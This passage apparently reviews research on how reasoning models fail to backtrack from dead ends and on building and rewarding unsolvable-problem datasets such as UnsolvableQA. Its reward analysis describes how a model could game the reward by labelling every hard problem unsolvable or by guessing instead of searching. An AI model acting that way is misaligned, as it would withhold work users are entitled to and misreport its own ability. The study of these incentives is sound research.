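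The researchers then tested whether a record of the failure would help. They took 24 failed attempts and restarted each from the same board in three ways, with the earlier history erased, with it kept, and with a summary of the failure written by the model. GPT-5.6 Sol ended in exactly the same dead end in 79% of these 72 retries. None of them completed the level, and neither did any of the 54 retries in a follow-up with all three models.

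In the follow-up, the original failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries with the history erased, 15 with a summary and 16 with the history kept. This doesn't establish that memory did harm, because when the researchers repeated 15 of the retries, eight ended differently.

The summaries help explain why memory helped so little. All 24 attributed the failure to poor execution or missing observations, and 15 recommended resuming the failed plan on the next attempt. None mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan. Some of the histories the model summarised stopped before the final screen, so they did not always show the deadlock. In several cases, though, earlier screens already showed that the holes were full.

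On the fourth hard level, the human and GPT-6 Astra both got stuck by filling all four free holes without removing a board. The human changed the opening, removed 12 of the 14 boards on the next attempt and cleared the level on the third. GPT-6 Astra, with code available, repeated the mistake in its first five attempts and cleared the level on its eighth.

### Losing track of the search

A model that reasons in text must work out from its own writing which state it is in, which choices it has tried and which values were guesses. An ordinary search program keeps this information in a stack of states to return to and a list of states already visited. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) suggests that models return to the wrong state or repeat earlier attempts because they lack such structures. QwQ's repetition of paths in Word Search is consistent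 with this explanation.

Lu and colleagues give two examples from the Game of 24, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 and QwQ-32B on the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. One model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 but eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. The other repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. Repetition can therefore slow a model down slightly or stop it from finding a solution at all. Lu and colleagues suggest a missing record as a potential cause of the repetition, but the examples do not show that it is.

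They also calculate how small lapses compound. Suppose a search tree has two branches at every decision and only one endpoint is a solution. If q is the probability that the model keeps both branches as options at a given decision, its chance of finding the solution in a tree of depth d is q^(d−1). With q = 0.95, the chance is about 60% at depth 11 and 8% at depth 51. A model can therefore look systematic on short puzzles and fail on long ones even if it is no more likely to lapse at each decision.

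A model can also lose track of its earlier steps while backtracking. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) prints a shortened transcript of Qwen3-4B-Thinking solving a Sudoku with 45 empty cells. After filling 28 cells, the model reaches one that it thinks could be 1 or 5. It explores the consequences of each and chooses 1. Several cells later, it finds two 1s in the same row and tries to go back, but it can't tell which values it had confirmed and which it had only assumed. It looks for the last position it was sure of, fails to find it and guesses. The final grid breaks three constraints.

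The model detected the contradiction and tried to return to the right choice, but it could not reconstruct the grid as it was at that point. One transcript can't show how often this happens. The puzzle already had a 1 in that row, so choosing 1 broke a rule immediately rather than leading to a hidden dead end.

Srivastava and colleagues report that, in 500 failed attempts by reasoning models, 87.6% of the corrections introduced new errors. The sample leaves out attempts that a correction saved, so this is not strong evidence that backtracking is hazardous. They also describe a logic problem with 12 true-or-false variables that both GPT-5 and o3 solved. They attribute this success to how little information the models had to track.

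Poor record-keeping does not fully explain why models miss dead ends. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often resumed options it had rejected, but that this did not make a wrong answer more likely. Models also sometimes write rejections that do not follow from the evidence, which makes their records less reliable. GPT-6 Astra revisited an earlier state in only 1% of its observed positions in Maze Paint, and four times on the hardest level of Nut and Bolt, where the human did so 115 times. However, the screen always showed the current position in both games, so GPT-6 Astra had to do much less of the tracking that Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed at.

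### Learning only from successes

The maze experiment in *BODHI* shows that training on clean solutions can stop a model from turning back at nearly every dead end. After fine-tuning on 30,000 solutions written by a program, Qwen3-8B gave the backtracking move a probability of zero at 2,422 of about 2,500 dead ends. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes reduced this number to 1,824, which is still most of the dead ends. Reinforcement learning may have fixed so few because a model cannot be rewarded for a move it never makes.

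The training data alone did not determine the result. SmolLM3-3B went through the same two stages, and its zero-probability dead ends fell from 476 after fine-tuning to 357 after reinforcement learning.

Changing the training data tests this more directly. When Beresnev and colleagues added failed branches and backtracking to Qwen3-0.6B's training examples for a path-finding task, its success rate was 72.7 percentage points higher than after training on correct paths alone. The evidence for larger models is less direct. Chen and colleagues suggest that a tendency to generate text forwards may explain why models in their Sudoku test were worse at going back than at moving on, but they did not test this.

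In Bolt Unscrew, GPT-5.6 Sol restarted in 23 of 24 cases after a hint, so a lack of retreat examples is a poor explanation for its behaviour. It had learned how to abandon an attempt, but not how to recognise when it should or how to play differently afterwards.

### What unsolvable examples could change

The four causes interfere with different steps of recovery, and unsolvable examples could help with some much more than with others.

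| Cause | Steps of recovery it affects | What unsolvable examples could plausibly change |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on successful paths | All four, because clean solutions contain none of them | Noticing a dead end, but going back only if the example continues past it |
| No reliable record | Choosing a return point and remembering what failed | Very little |
| Judging moves by visible progress | Noticing early and continuing differently | Choice of moves, if the examples compare losing moves with safe ones |
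| Blaming a slip in execution | Noticing, and remembering why the attempt failed | Recognition that repeated failures can mean a lost position |

The tendency to blame failures on a slip, such as a missed click, is the most promising target for training. GPT-5.6 Sol acted correctly once it had the right diagnosis, and training on lost positions could teach models to make that diagnosis. The training data would also need positions in which a click really had missed. Otherwise, a model could learn to restart whenever an action failed, which would be a bad habit in ordinary computer use.

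Teaching a model to avoid moves that make a puzzle unsolvable requires more specific examples than puzzles that are unsolvable from the start, because those contain no such move. Two moves from the same Bolt Unscrew board, one that leaves it solvable and one that doesn't, would show the model which move to avoid. Even these examples may not help much. The rule card had only a modest benefit, and stating a fact about a game is a different skill from using it to plan.

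Training on unsolvable problems is least likely to improve record-keeping, because the model stops once it has labelled a problem unsolvable. To practise restoring an earlier state, the model would need longer examples that include the return, or a program could keep the record for it.

If these explanations are right, training a model only to detect dead ends should improve its recovery rate much more than its completion rate. The hints in Bolt Unscrew had this effect. They got GPT-5.6 Sol back to a playable board almost every time, but in three-quarters of those runs it made the board unplayable again.

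## Building unsolvable problems and dead-end states

The first decision in building training data is where to put the dead end. It can be the starting position, which makes the whole problem unsolvable, or a later state in a problem that has a solution. Unsolvable problems are easier to build and score because the correct response is a single label, but a model can practice backtracking only from dead ends in solvable problems.

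Only some puzzles have dead-end states. Four of the six games in *LongPuzzleBench* have none. The Game of 24 has them because each operation permanently uses up two numbers.

### Puzzles a program can prove unsolvable

Peng and colleagues built UnsolvableQA, a dataset of logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems. For the logic puzzles, one program generates candidates and a solver checks whether each one has a solution. Because the label comes from the solver, a poor generator wastes time but doesn't cause wrong labels.

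Unsolvable Game of 24 problems need the least design. Peng and colleagues draw sets of four to six whole numbers between 1 and 13 until an exhaustive search finds a set with no solution. They therefore can't control why a set is unsolvable. Some sets fail because the numbers are too small, which a model can easily detect, and others only because no combination happens to make 24.

Hamiltonian problems ask for a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. In the cycle version, the route must also return to its start. Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since 20 points allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Peng and colleagues instead translate the question into a satisfiability problem, which is a set of true-or-false variables and rules they must obey. Each variable stands for a statement of the form "point v comes i-th on the route". The rules require that every position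 holds one point, every point fills one position, and points in consecutive positions are linked in the network. A satisfiability solver then either finds values that obey all the rules, which give a route, or proves that no route exists.

Here the researchers create the defect deliberately by splitting the network into unconnected parts, forcing all traffic through a bottleneck, or adding points with too few links. If three points each have a single link, for example, no route can visit them all, because a route has only two ends. The generator then adds random links that preserve the defect, and the solver confirms that no route exists.

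In Hitori, the player shades cells of a number grid until no unshaded number repeats in any row or column. Shaded cells may not share an edge, and the unshaded cells must stay connected. Peng and colleagues describe planting conflicting constraints in these grids, but their published algorithm draws random grids and keeps those for which a constraint solver finds no solution. One of their examples, a four-by-four grid, shows how well hidden the conflict can be. Only the five cells that cause it are filled in here:

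| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| · | · | 3 | 3 |
| · | · | · | 2 |
| · | · | · | 2 |
| · | · | · | 2 |

The last column contains three 2s in a row. Two of them must be shaded, and shaded cells can't touch, so the upper and lower 2s are shaded. The 3 in the top right corner is directly above a shaded cell, so it must stay unshaded. The other 3 in the top row must therefore be shaded, which cuts the corner off from the rest of the grid.

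### One blocked cell in a maze

The maze generator starts from a solvable maze, finds the routes from start (S) to exit (E), and puts a wall on a junction that they all share. In this small example, # is a wall:

```
Solvable          Unsolvable
S . . # #         S . . # #
. # . # #         . # . # #
. . . . .         . . # . .
# # . # .         # # . # .
# # . . E         # # . . E
```

The maze on the left has four routes, because there are two ways to reach the centre and two ways to go on from it. All four pass through the centre, so one wall there blocks them all. A program confirms this with a breadth-first search, which lists every cell reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. In the maze on the right, the search reaches seven cells, including S but not E.

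A wall in the cell directly above the centre would not be enough, because the route down the left side would remain open. When the search finds a detour, Peng and colleagues either discard the maze or block routes until none is left. The solvable maze could still be useful for training on dead-end states, because a solver that goes right from S runs into a dead end.

### Contradictions in mathematics

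No simple program can decide whether a competition problem has an answer, so for mathematics Peng and colleagues relied on models. They began with problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) that DeepSeek-Reasoner could solve. The model then planned a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step of the solution to violate a basic mathematical rule. Finally, it wrote a new problem around the contradiction in the style of the original.

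In one of the resulting problems, N is the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000. The task is to find Q + R, with the added condition that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Only 5,624 and 5,694 have the digit property, so N is 5,694 and Q + R is 5 + 694 = 699. The added condition fails because dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 3 for 5,694 and 6 for 699.

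A model can reach 699 without using that condition, so the contradiction is easy to ignore. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the solvable AIME problems in the test set but flagged only 21.2% of the contradictory ones.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked each new problem in up to two rounds. In the first, it received only the problem and had to find the contradiction. If it failed, it received the problem again along with the planned contradiction, and judged whether the problem was unsolvable. The second round provides much weaker evidence, because the prompt reveals the expected conclusion. A useful control would give the checker solvable problems with invented contradictions and count how often it judges them unsolvable. Peng and colleagues verified the mathematics problems in the final test set by hand, but not those in the training set.

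The finished dataset has 637 training problems, of which 289 are unsolvable, and 899 test problems, of which 441 are unsolvable.

| Type of problem | Training: solvable / unsolvable | Test: solvable / unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 48 / 48 | 48 / 50 |
| Hamiltonian path | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Hitori | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Maze | 100 / 59 | 200 / 194 |
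| AIME | 50 / 32 | 60 / 47 |

### Missing information is a different defect

A problem with missing information usually has several possible answers, unlike a contradictory problem, which has none. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) gives an example. Someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number was erased? In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, and the answer is 7, from the list 1 to 69. Without that detail, the answer could also be 37, from the list 27 to 44.

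The example comes from Synthetic Unanswerable Math, a dataset that Song and colleagues made by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems. They gave the model five kinds of defect to choose from, illustrated by simple word problems:

| Defect | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Key information deleted | Suzanne is sponsored by the kilometre for a 5-kilometre race | The length of the race is gone |
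| Ambiguous key information | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones | She has "more than 20" white pebbles |
| Unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Unrelated object | Three named children share marbles, and the question is how many Alex has | The question is how many Johnson has, who is not one of the three |
| Question deleted | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" | "How?" |

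Of the dataset's five defects, only the unrealistic condition resembles a contradiction. The difference between contradictions and missing information matters for backtracking, because a solver at a dead end has too few options, while a solver with missing information has too many and should ask for the missing fact. The dataset uses "I don't know" as the correct response to all five defects, which is also what a model should say about a problem that is too hard for it.

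Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, argue for keeping three types of question separate: those that break a formal rule, such as 84 ÷ 0, those whose answer is not in the evidence provided, and those that rest on a false assumption. Each type needs its own way of establishing the correct label.

### Labelling a state by searching below it

To label a puzzle state as solvable or a dead end, a program has to search every state that can follow from it. Chen and colleagues define the smallest move for each puzzle, such as adding one digit to a Sudoku grid or combining two numbers in the Game of 24, so that the search skips no state. The program then labels the states from the end of the search tree back to the start. A complete solution is solvable, and an earlier state is solvable if at least one of its next states is. Otherwise, it is a dead end.

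A single solution proves that a state is solvable, but proving that it is a dead end usually takes a complete search. If the search runs out of time before finding a solution, the state may still be solvable, so its label is unknown. When a Sudoku has exactly one solution, a partly filled grid can be completed only if every digit so far matches that solution, so the program can compare the two instead of searching.

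Logic grid puzzles are harder to work with because their rules are written in English. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the clues into code, checked the translations by hand and confirmed that the known solutions satisfied the code. The last check catches translations that are too strict, since they would reject the right answer, but it misses those that are too loose, which could make some dead ends look solvable. Counting the solutions the code allows would expose many overly loose translations, because a puzzle meant to have one solution would have several.

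Picking states at random from the labeled tree would produce almost only dead ends. From 3, 3, 8, 8, only one first move can lead to 24, and even after that move, only one of the 18 possible next moves keeps 24 reachable. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled solvable and unsolvable states separately, aiming for equal numbers of each.

They also spread dead ends and solvable states evenly over the depths of the tree. In the Game of 24, a state with two numbers left takes at most six calculations to check, while a state with three numbers takes many more. In Sudoku, the models they tested were more often right about grids with fewer empty cells. If most dead ends came from late in the tree and most solvable states from early on, a model could predict the label by counting the remaining numbers or empty cells. The labels should therefore balance at each depth, not just in total.

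States from the same puzzle also resemble one another. The 500 Sudoku states in this benchmark come from only 51 puzzles, about ten states each. A project that uses such states for both training and testing should keep all the states from a puzzle in the same set. Otherwise a model could be tested on a grid nearly identical to one it was trained on.

### Wrong labels

The risk of wrong labels is greatest when models write the problems. When Song and colleagues reviewed 300 random samples by hand, they judged 86.93% of o3-mini's altered problems correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Many of GPT-4o's failed problems were still answerable or were broken in a trivial way. The instructions had told both models to try solving their rewrites and to change them again if they succeeded, so self-checking was not enough. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two reviewers' agreement scored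 0.519 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A checker can verify more firmly that a problem is missing information, because two different answers that both fit the problem prove that it has no single answer. For example, both 7 and 37 fit the blackboard problem. If a problem is labeled contradictory, a checker can look for an answer that satisfies every condition, and finding one proves the label wrong.

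Even simple questions need to be checked for errors. Du and Hu had a model generate 800 pairs of mathematics questions, each with an answerable and an unanswerable question. Earlier versions of the dataset contained 16 mislabelled questions about limits in the answerable group and three faulty questions about derivatives in the unanswerable group. Their Python questions were easier to verify, because running an expression shows whether it returns a value or an error.

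A label can also be correct under a definition that doesn't suit the purpose. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem "unsolvable" if the model's accuracy on it is 0.5 or lower, so the label describes the model's ability rather than whether a solution exists.

### Cues that give away the answer

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn the wrong lesson if solvable and unsolvable problems look different. In the maze example, the unsolvable version has one more wall. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to associate extra walls with the word "unsolvable" without looking for a route. One remedy is to add a wall to the solvable maze too, without blocking every route.

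The networks in UnsolvableQA contain a stronger cue, because a point with a single link immediately rules out a Hamiltonian cycle. A model could therefore do well on many of these problems by counting links. This shortcut is legitimate, but it doesn't teach the model to recognize dead ends that require a search. The Petersen graph, a network of ten points with three links each, has no bottleneck or isolated part and still has no Hamiltonian cycle. Including more networks like this and scoring them separately would show whether a model can do more than count links.

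Wording can also reveal that a problem is unsolvable. Song and colleagues told o3-mini to avoid words such as "unspecified" and "missing", and let it decline to alter a problem when every change would be obvious. Deleting information also tends to shorten a problem, and banning certain words does not remove that clue.

Du and Hu used near-identical pairs to remove such cues. The two questions in a pair involve the same operation and use a similar template, but only one has an answer. After removing duplicates, they tested whether length alone could identify the unanswerable questions. Length ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one 49.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. The same test would work for the number of walls in a maze, the fewest links at any point in a network, or the sum of the numbers in a Game of 24. If a classifier given only such a feature beats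 chance, the dataset needs more work.

A natural way to pair a dead-end state with a solvable one is to make two different moves from the same position. *LongPuzzleBench* illustrates this with a Nut and Bolt board on which one move keeps the level solvable and another looks like progress but loses it. The loss becomes visible only three moves later. Exhaustive search confirmed both outcomes. The two resulting boards come from the same puzzle, at the same depth, and differ by only one move, so little besides solvability distinguishes them. A model's own failed attempts are another source of such pairs.

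### Imbalance and easy guesses

UnsolvableQA has nearly equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems overall, but 63% of its training mazes and 61% of its training AIME problems are solvable, so a model could learn to favour "solvable" in just these two areas. The remedy is to balance the labels within each type of problem and to report what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Chen and colleagues listed a baseline of 50% for their logic grid puzzles, but always answering "unsolvable" would have scored well above that. Their puzzle labels were unbalanced because they found too few solvable states with at least one unsolvable next state, which they needed to test whether models avoid bad moves.

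Balancing solvable and unsolvable problems doesn't prevent easy guesses, because solving a problem can be much harder than declaring it unsolvable. In a maze, a model must get every move right to find a route, but it can label the maze unsolvable with a single guess. Before any training on UnsolvableQA, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the test mazes but correctly labelled 85.6% of the easy unsolvable ones and 80.0% of the hard ones.

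Ding and colleagues encountered the same problem when building LongReasonArena. In one task, a model must find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to zero. If there are none, the model can try a few combinations, give up and correctly answer that no solution exists, even though a full search would take thousands of steps. Partly for this reason, they discarded any problem that a leading model solved on all five inputs.

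The rule is imprecise for this purpose because it also discards problems that the models solved without guessing and misses many that reward guessing. If half of a task's inputs have no solution, a model that always answers "none" has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so the rule usually keeps the task.

Paired problems are also a better check here. No three numbers in the list −5, 1, 2, 7 add up to zero, but changing the 7 to a 3 makes −5, 2 and 3 a solution. If a model gets credit only when it answers correctly for both lists, always answering "none" scores zero. Under the same rule, Qwen3-1.7B would have scored zero on paired mazes.

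Another option is to ask the model to explain why a problem can't be solved. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, did this with problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Qwen3-14B declined to answer 54.2% of the unanswerable problems, but correctly explained what was wrong with only 48.2%. For a puzzle, the explanation could be a short proof that a program can check, such as the list of cells reachable from the start of a maze.

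## Rewarding a model for detecting unsolvable problems

If a dataset includes unsolvable problems, a verifier can reward a model for identifying them. Peng and colleagues designed such a reward, UnsolvableRL, and used it to train small models on UnsolvableQA, their collection of solvable and unsolvable problems. After 320 training steps, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43.4% to 69.4%, and its detection rate for unsolvable problems rose from 38.8% to 87.5%.

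Peng and colleagues think these two gains are connected, and that learning to identify unsolvable problems also makes a model more rigorous on the problems it can solve. Their control runs give this little support. More than half of the gain in solving also appeared in a run with no unsolvable problems, and the unsolvable problems mainly improved detection.

### Four responses and their rewards

The instructions give the model three ways to finish. It can answer the problem, write "unsolvable", or write "beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and likely to be wrong. A program reads the final response and assigns the reward:

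| Final response | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | Does not exist |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 rather than a negative one, so that calculation errors don't discourage the model from trying. The −0.5 penalty is meant to stop the model from labelling every difficult problem unsolvable. The last row is a calibration term for abstaining, which depends on how often the model gets the problem right.

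Training uses GRPO with 12 attempts per problem. GRPO scores attempts relative to one another, so a reward of 0 isn't always neutral. Suppose nine attempts at a solvable problem give wrong answers, which earn 0, and three say "unsolvable", which is penalized. The wrong answers each score +0.58 and the "unsolvable" attempts −1.73, so training makes the wrong answers more likely. A penalty of −2 would produce the same scores because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The size of the penalty matters only when the group contains a third kind of result, such as a correct answer.

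With UnsolvableRL, the model can also learn from a problem when all 12 attempts fail, if some of them end in "unsolvable" or "beyond my capabilities". It learns only which label to use, though, not how to solve the problem. Groups in which every attempt fails are fairly common in competition mathematics. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), which uses "unsolvable" for problems that are too hard for the model, Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 problems.

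### When it pays to say "unsolvable"

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see by leaving out the option to abstain. Let q be the model's belief that a problem is unsolvable, and p its chance of answering correctly if the problem is solvable. The expected rewards are then:

- saying "unsolvable": q − 0.5(1 − q)
- attempting an answer: (1 − q)p

Saying "unsolvable" pays more when q is greater than (p + 0.5)/(p + 1.5). Without the penalty, the threshold is p/(p + 1).

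| Chance of solving it if solvable (p) | Threshold without penalty | Threshold with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Without the penalty, a model that solves 60% of solvable problems should say "unsolvable" whenever it thinks the chance of unsolvability is above 37.5%, even if it considers the problem more likely to be solvable. With the penalty, it should do so only when that chance is above about 52%.

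The figure 0.375 appears twice in the table because a penalty of 0.5 changes the threshold by the same amount as raising p by 0.5. Peng and colleagues calculate that, without a penalty, a weak model with p = 0.1 should attempt an answer only if it is more than 91% sure that a solution exists. A model that starts out weak could therefore learn to call every problem unsolvable and never practise solving.

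A heavier penalty should make a model more reluctant to use the label, and Peng and colleagues found this in a short experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps with each of three penalties and averaged two runs per penalty. Detection fell from 75.8% with a penalty of −0.5 to 72.0% with −1 and 69.4% with −2, while accuracy on solvable problems barely rose, from 47.0% to 47.4% and 47.9%. They kept the penalty of −0.5.

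The calculation is only a guide to what training will do, because it assumes the model has a definite belief and maximises its expected reward, whereas GRPO adjusts probabilities using rescaled scores.

### A rising threshold for abstaining

The calibration term is λ(τ − β), where β is the share of the group's 12 attempts that are correct, τ is a target accuracy and λ sets the term's weight. Abstaining earns a positive reward when the model's accuracy is below the target and a negative one when it is above. The target rises linearly from 0.4 to 1.0 over 400 steps, so it was 0.88 when the main runs ended at step 320.

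With λ set to 1 for illustration, the reward for abstaining changes as follows:

| Correct attempts | At the start (τ = 0.4) | At step 320 (τ = 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | +0.23 | +0.71 |
| 9 of 12 | −0.35 | +0.13 |

Abstaining can have a positive reward and still be a worse choice than answering. A model that gets nine of twelve attempts right receives an average reward of 0.75 for answering, compared with 0.13 for abstaining. If no attempt in the group abstains, the average reward for answering is β, so abstaining has a higher reward only when β is below half of τ. That cutoff is 20% accuracy at the start of training and 44% at step 320.

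Peng and colleagues argue that the target has to rise because, as the model improves, β will exceed a fixed target, abstaining will earn a negative reward, and the model will have to guess at problems it can't solve. This argument works if β is averaged over a whole batch of easy and hard problems, as in their derivation. But they define the reward using a separate β for each problem. Under that definition, a model that solves a problem once in twelve attempts still earns +0.32 for abstaining on it at a fixed target of 0.4, however good the model has become at other problems.

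Fixing the target at 0.4 instead of letting it rise made a modest difference. Qwen3-4B ended training with an abstention rate of 4.4% under the fixed target, compared with 6.9% under the rising one. The fixed target gave lower accuracy on solvable problems (66.1% against 69.4%) but a higher detection rate. The average of these two scores was almost identical under both schedules, so the schedule mostly affected the balance between solving and detecting.

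Setting a higher target from the start made the model more cautious. In 40-step runs, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 increased abstention from 9.2% to 16.3%, while the share of correct responses fell from 61.4% to 58.9%.

### What changed in Qwen3-4B

The overall scores are averages over seven test sets, and the gains varied widely from one test set to another. The table shows percentages before and after the full 320 steps.

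| Test set | Solvable accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 81.0 → 94.5 | 17.0 → 99.0 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 37.5 → 41.1 | 57.0 → 94.5 |
| Hamiltonian path | 37.0 → 55.0 | 56.5 → 96.5 |
| Hitori | 34.5 → 63.5 | 6.5 → 94.5 |
| Maze, easy | 32.7 → 96.5 | 55.6 → 98.9 |
| Maze, hard | 13.3 → 65.8 | 64.5 → 89.0 |
| AIME | 67.9 → 69.6 | 14.8 → 40.4 |
| Average | 43.4 → 69.4 | 38.8 → 87.5 |

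Mazes, which make up two of the seven sets, account for almost two-thirds of the gain in accuracy on solvable problems. The model was initially bad at them. Accuracy on AIME competition problems, where the model was already fairly strong, rose by only 1.7 points.

The detection rates are hard to interpret alone because Peng and colleagues don't report how often the model called solvable problems unsolvable. However, the model's accuracy on solvable problems limits how often it could have made this mistake. In the Game of 24, the trained model solved 94.5% of the solvable problems, so it called at most 5.5% of them unsolvable. On easy mazes, the maximum is 3.5%. The model clearly learned to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones in these two sets.

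For Hamiltonian cycles, the ceiling is 58.9%. A detection rate of 94.5% could mean that the model is good at recognising networks without such a cycle or that it gives up on most networks, and the published scores don't show which.

Qwen3-4B's final detection rate was slightly higher than those of two much larger models, DeepSeek V3.2 (84.4%) and Gemini 3 Pro (84.1%). But Qwen3-4B had trained on the same kinds of puzzle as those in the test, and it solved 69.4% of the solvable problems, compared with 97.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

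### Separating practice from unsolvable data

To measure what the unsolvable problems contributed, Peng and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3-4B for 120 steps each, with and without unsolvable problems and with and without the penalty. Comparing one model before and after training wouldn't isolate that contribution, because the training also included solvable mazes, Hitori grids and other puzzles.

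The solvable accuracies below cover all seven test sets. The detection rates are averages over the six puzzle sets. They exclude AIME because Peng and colleagues report two different sets of AIME detection scores, which give 40.4% and 62.2% for the same fully trained model.

| Training | Solvable accuracy (%) | Detection on puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| Solvable problems, no penalty | 57.7 | 69.0 |
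| Solvable problems, penalty | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| Solvable and unsolvable, no penalty | 60.6 | 93.8 |
| Solvable and unsolvable, penalty | 62.6 | 89.7 |

Training on solvable problems alone, without the penalty, raised solvable accuracy by 14.3 points. Adding unsolvable problems raised it by another 2.9 points, and then adding the penalty raised it by another 2.0. Both additions seem to help a little when made in this order.

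The remaining version, which used solvable problems with the penalty, had the highest accuracy of the four, at 65.2%. Adding unsolvable problems to that version lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, about as much as they raised it in the other comparison. On average, the unsolvable problems made almost no difference to solving.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed a similar pattern. Its accuracy on solvable problems was highest, at 26.5%, when it trained only on solvable problems with the penalty. Adding unsolvable problems lowered that accuracy to 24.2% with the penalty, and from 22.2% to 21.6% without it. In both models, the penalty improved accuracy on solvable problems more than the unsolvable data did, probably because it discouraged the model from giving up on solvable problems.

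These differences are only a few points, and each version was trained only once, which Peng and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources. A second run of each version could change their order. The rest of Qwen3-4B's improvement, from 62.6% to 69.4%, came between steps 120 and 320, and there is no 320-step run on solvable problems alone to compare it with.

The comparison also matches training steps but not data. The full training set contains 348 solvable problems and 289 unsolvable ones, and Peng and colleagues don't describe replacing the 289 with extra solvable problems in the solvable-only runs. At 14 problems per step, 120 steps cover 1,680 problems, counting repeats. If the solvable-only runs used just the 348, they went through them nearly five times. The mixed runs went through all 637 fewer than three times, and only about 920 of the 1,680 were solvable.

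The mixed runs' more varied data could have helped them. But they reached similar solvable accuracy with little more than half as much training on solvable problems, so the time spent on unsolvable ones wasn't wasted. Two further runs would help separate these effects. One would replace the unsolvable problems with 289 new solvable ones, and the other would use the same number of turns on solvable problems as the mixed runs.

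The effect on detection is much clearer. Unsolvable data raised it by 24.8 points without the penalty and by 39.1 with it. But training on solvable problems alone raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate in the Game of 24 from 17% to 92%, so Peng and colleagues overstate the case when they call unsolvable data a prerequisite for detection. The trained model also solved 83% of the solvable games, so false alarms can't explain the result. This model had never been rewarded for saying "unsolvable". It may have become better at searching, and so better at detecting when a search had run out of options.

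### The collapse without unsolvable data

When Qwen3-1.7B was trained only on solvable problems, adding the penalty lowered its overall detection rate from about 70% to 4.2%, compared with 41.7% before any training. The model no longer flagged any unsolvable mazes, and its detection rate in the Game of 24 fell from 88% to 2%.

This follows from the rewards. If every training problem has a solution, "unsolvable" is always wrong and carries a penalty of 0.5, while a wrong answer carries none. The best policy is therefore never to use the label, and the model gets no reward for learning when it applies.

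Peng and colleagues call this "capability collapse", although the model had the highest accuracy of the four versions on solvable problems. It may also still have been able to recognise unsolvable ones. The model may have searched, found no solution, and given an answer anyway because that was the safer response. Asking it directly whether each problem had a solution, with no penalty attached, would help to settle this.

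Qwen3-4B declined less. Its average detection rate on puzzles fell from 69.0% to 50.6%. Detection dropped from 92.0% to 12.5% in the Game of 24 and from 20.0% to 4.0% in Hitori, but rose from 76.6% to 83.2% on easy mazes and from 60.5% to 72.0% on hard ones.

To explain the difference between the models, Peng and colleagues suggest that small models represent solvable and unsolvable problems in similar ways. They treat the choice to reject a problem as a score, w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of numbers that represents problem x inside the model and w is a list of learned weights. When the model wrongly rejects a solvable problem s, training shifts w away from φ(s). The score of an unsolvable problem u then changes by an amount proportional to

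−P(reject s) × φ(s) · φ(u)

If the two representations are similar, the product φ(s) · φ(u) is large and positive, and learning to accept s also makes the model accept u. If they are orthogonal, the product is zero and the model still rejects u. Including unsolvable problems in the training set would push w in the opposite direction.

Peng and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not measure the representations. The difference between Qwen3-4B's results on mazes and on the game of 24 suggests that model size is only part of the explanation. If the hypothesis is right, the larger model would have to represent solvable and unsolvable mazes differently but solvable and unsolvable games of 24 similarly. That could be true, and researchers could check it by comparing the model's internal activity on solvable and unsolvable problems in each task.

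### Better detection without better solving

Only Qwen3-4B became much better at solving problems. After 320 steps, Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate had risen from 41.7% to 76.4%, but its accuracy on solvable problems had risen only from 23.0% to 25.5%.

Mazes are the extreme case. After training, the model still solved none of the solvable ones, but it flagged 95.2% of the easy unsolvable ones (up from 85.6%) and 79.0% of the hard unsolvable ones (down from 80.0%). Its false alarm rate could therefore be as high as 100%, and it may have called nearly every maze unsolvable.

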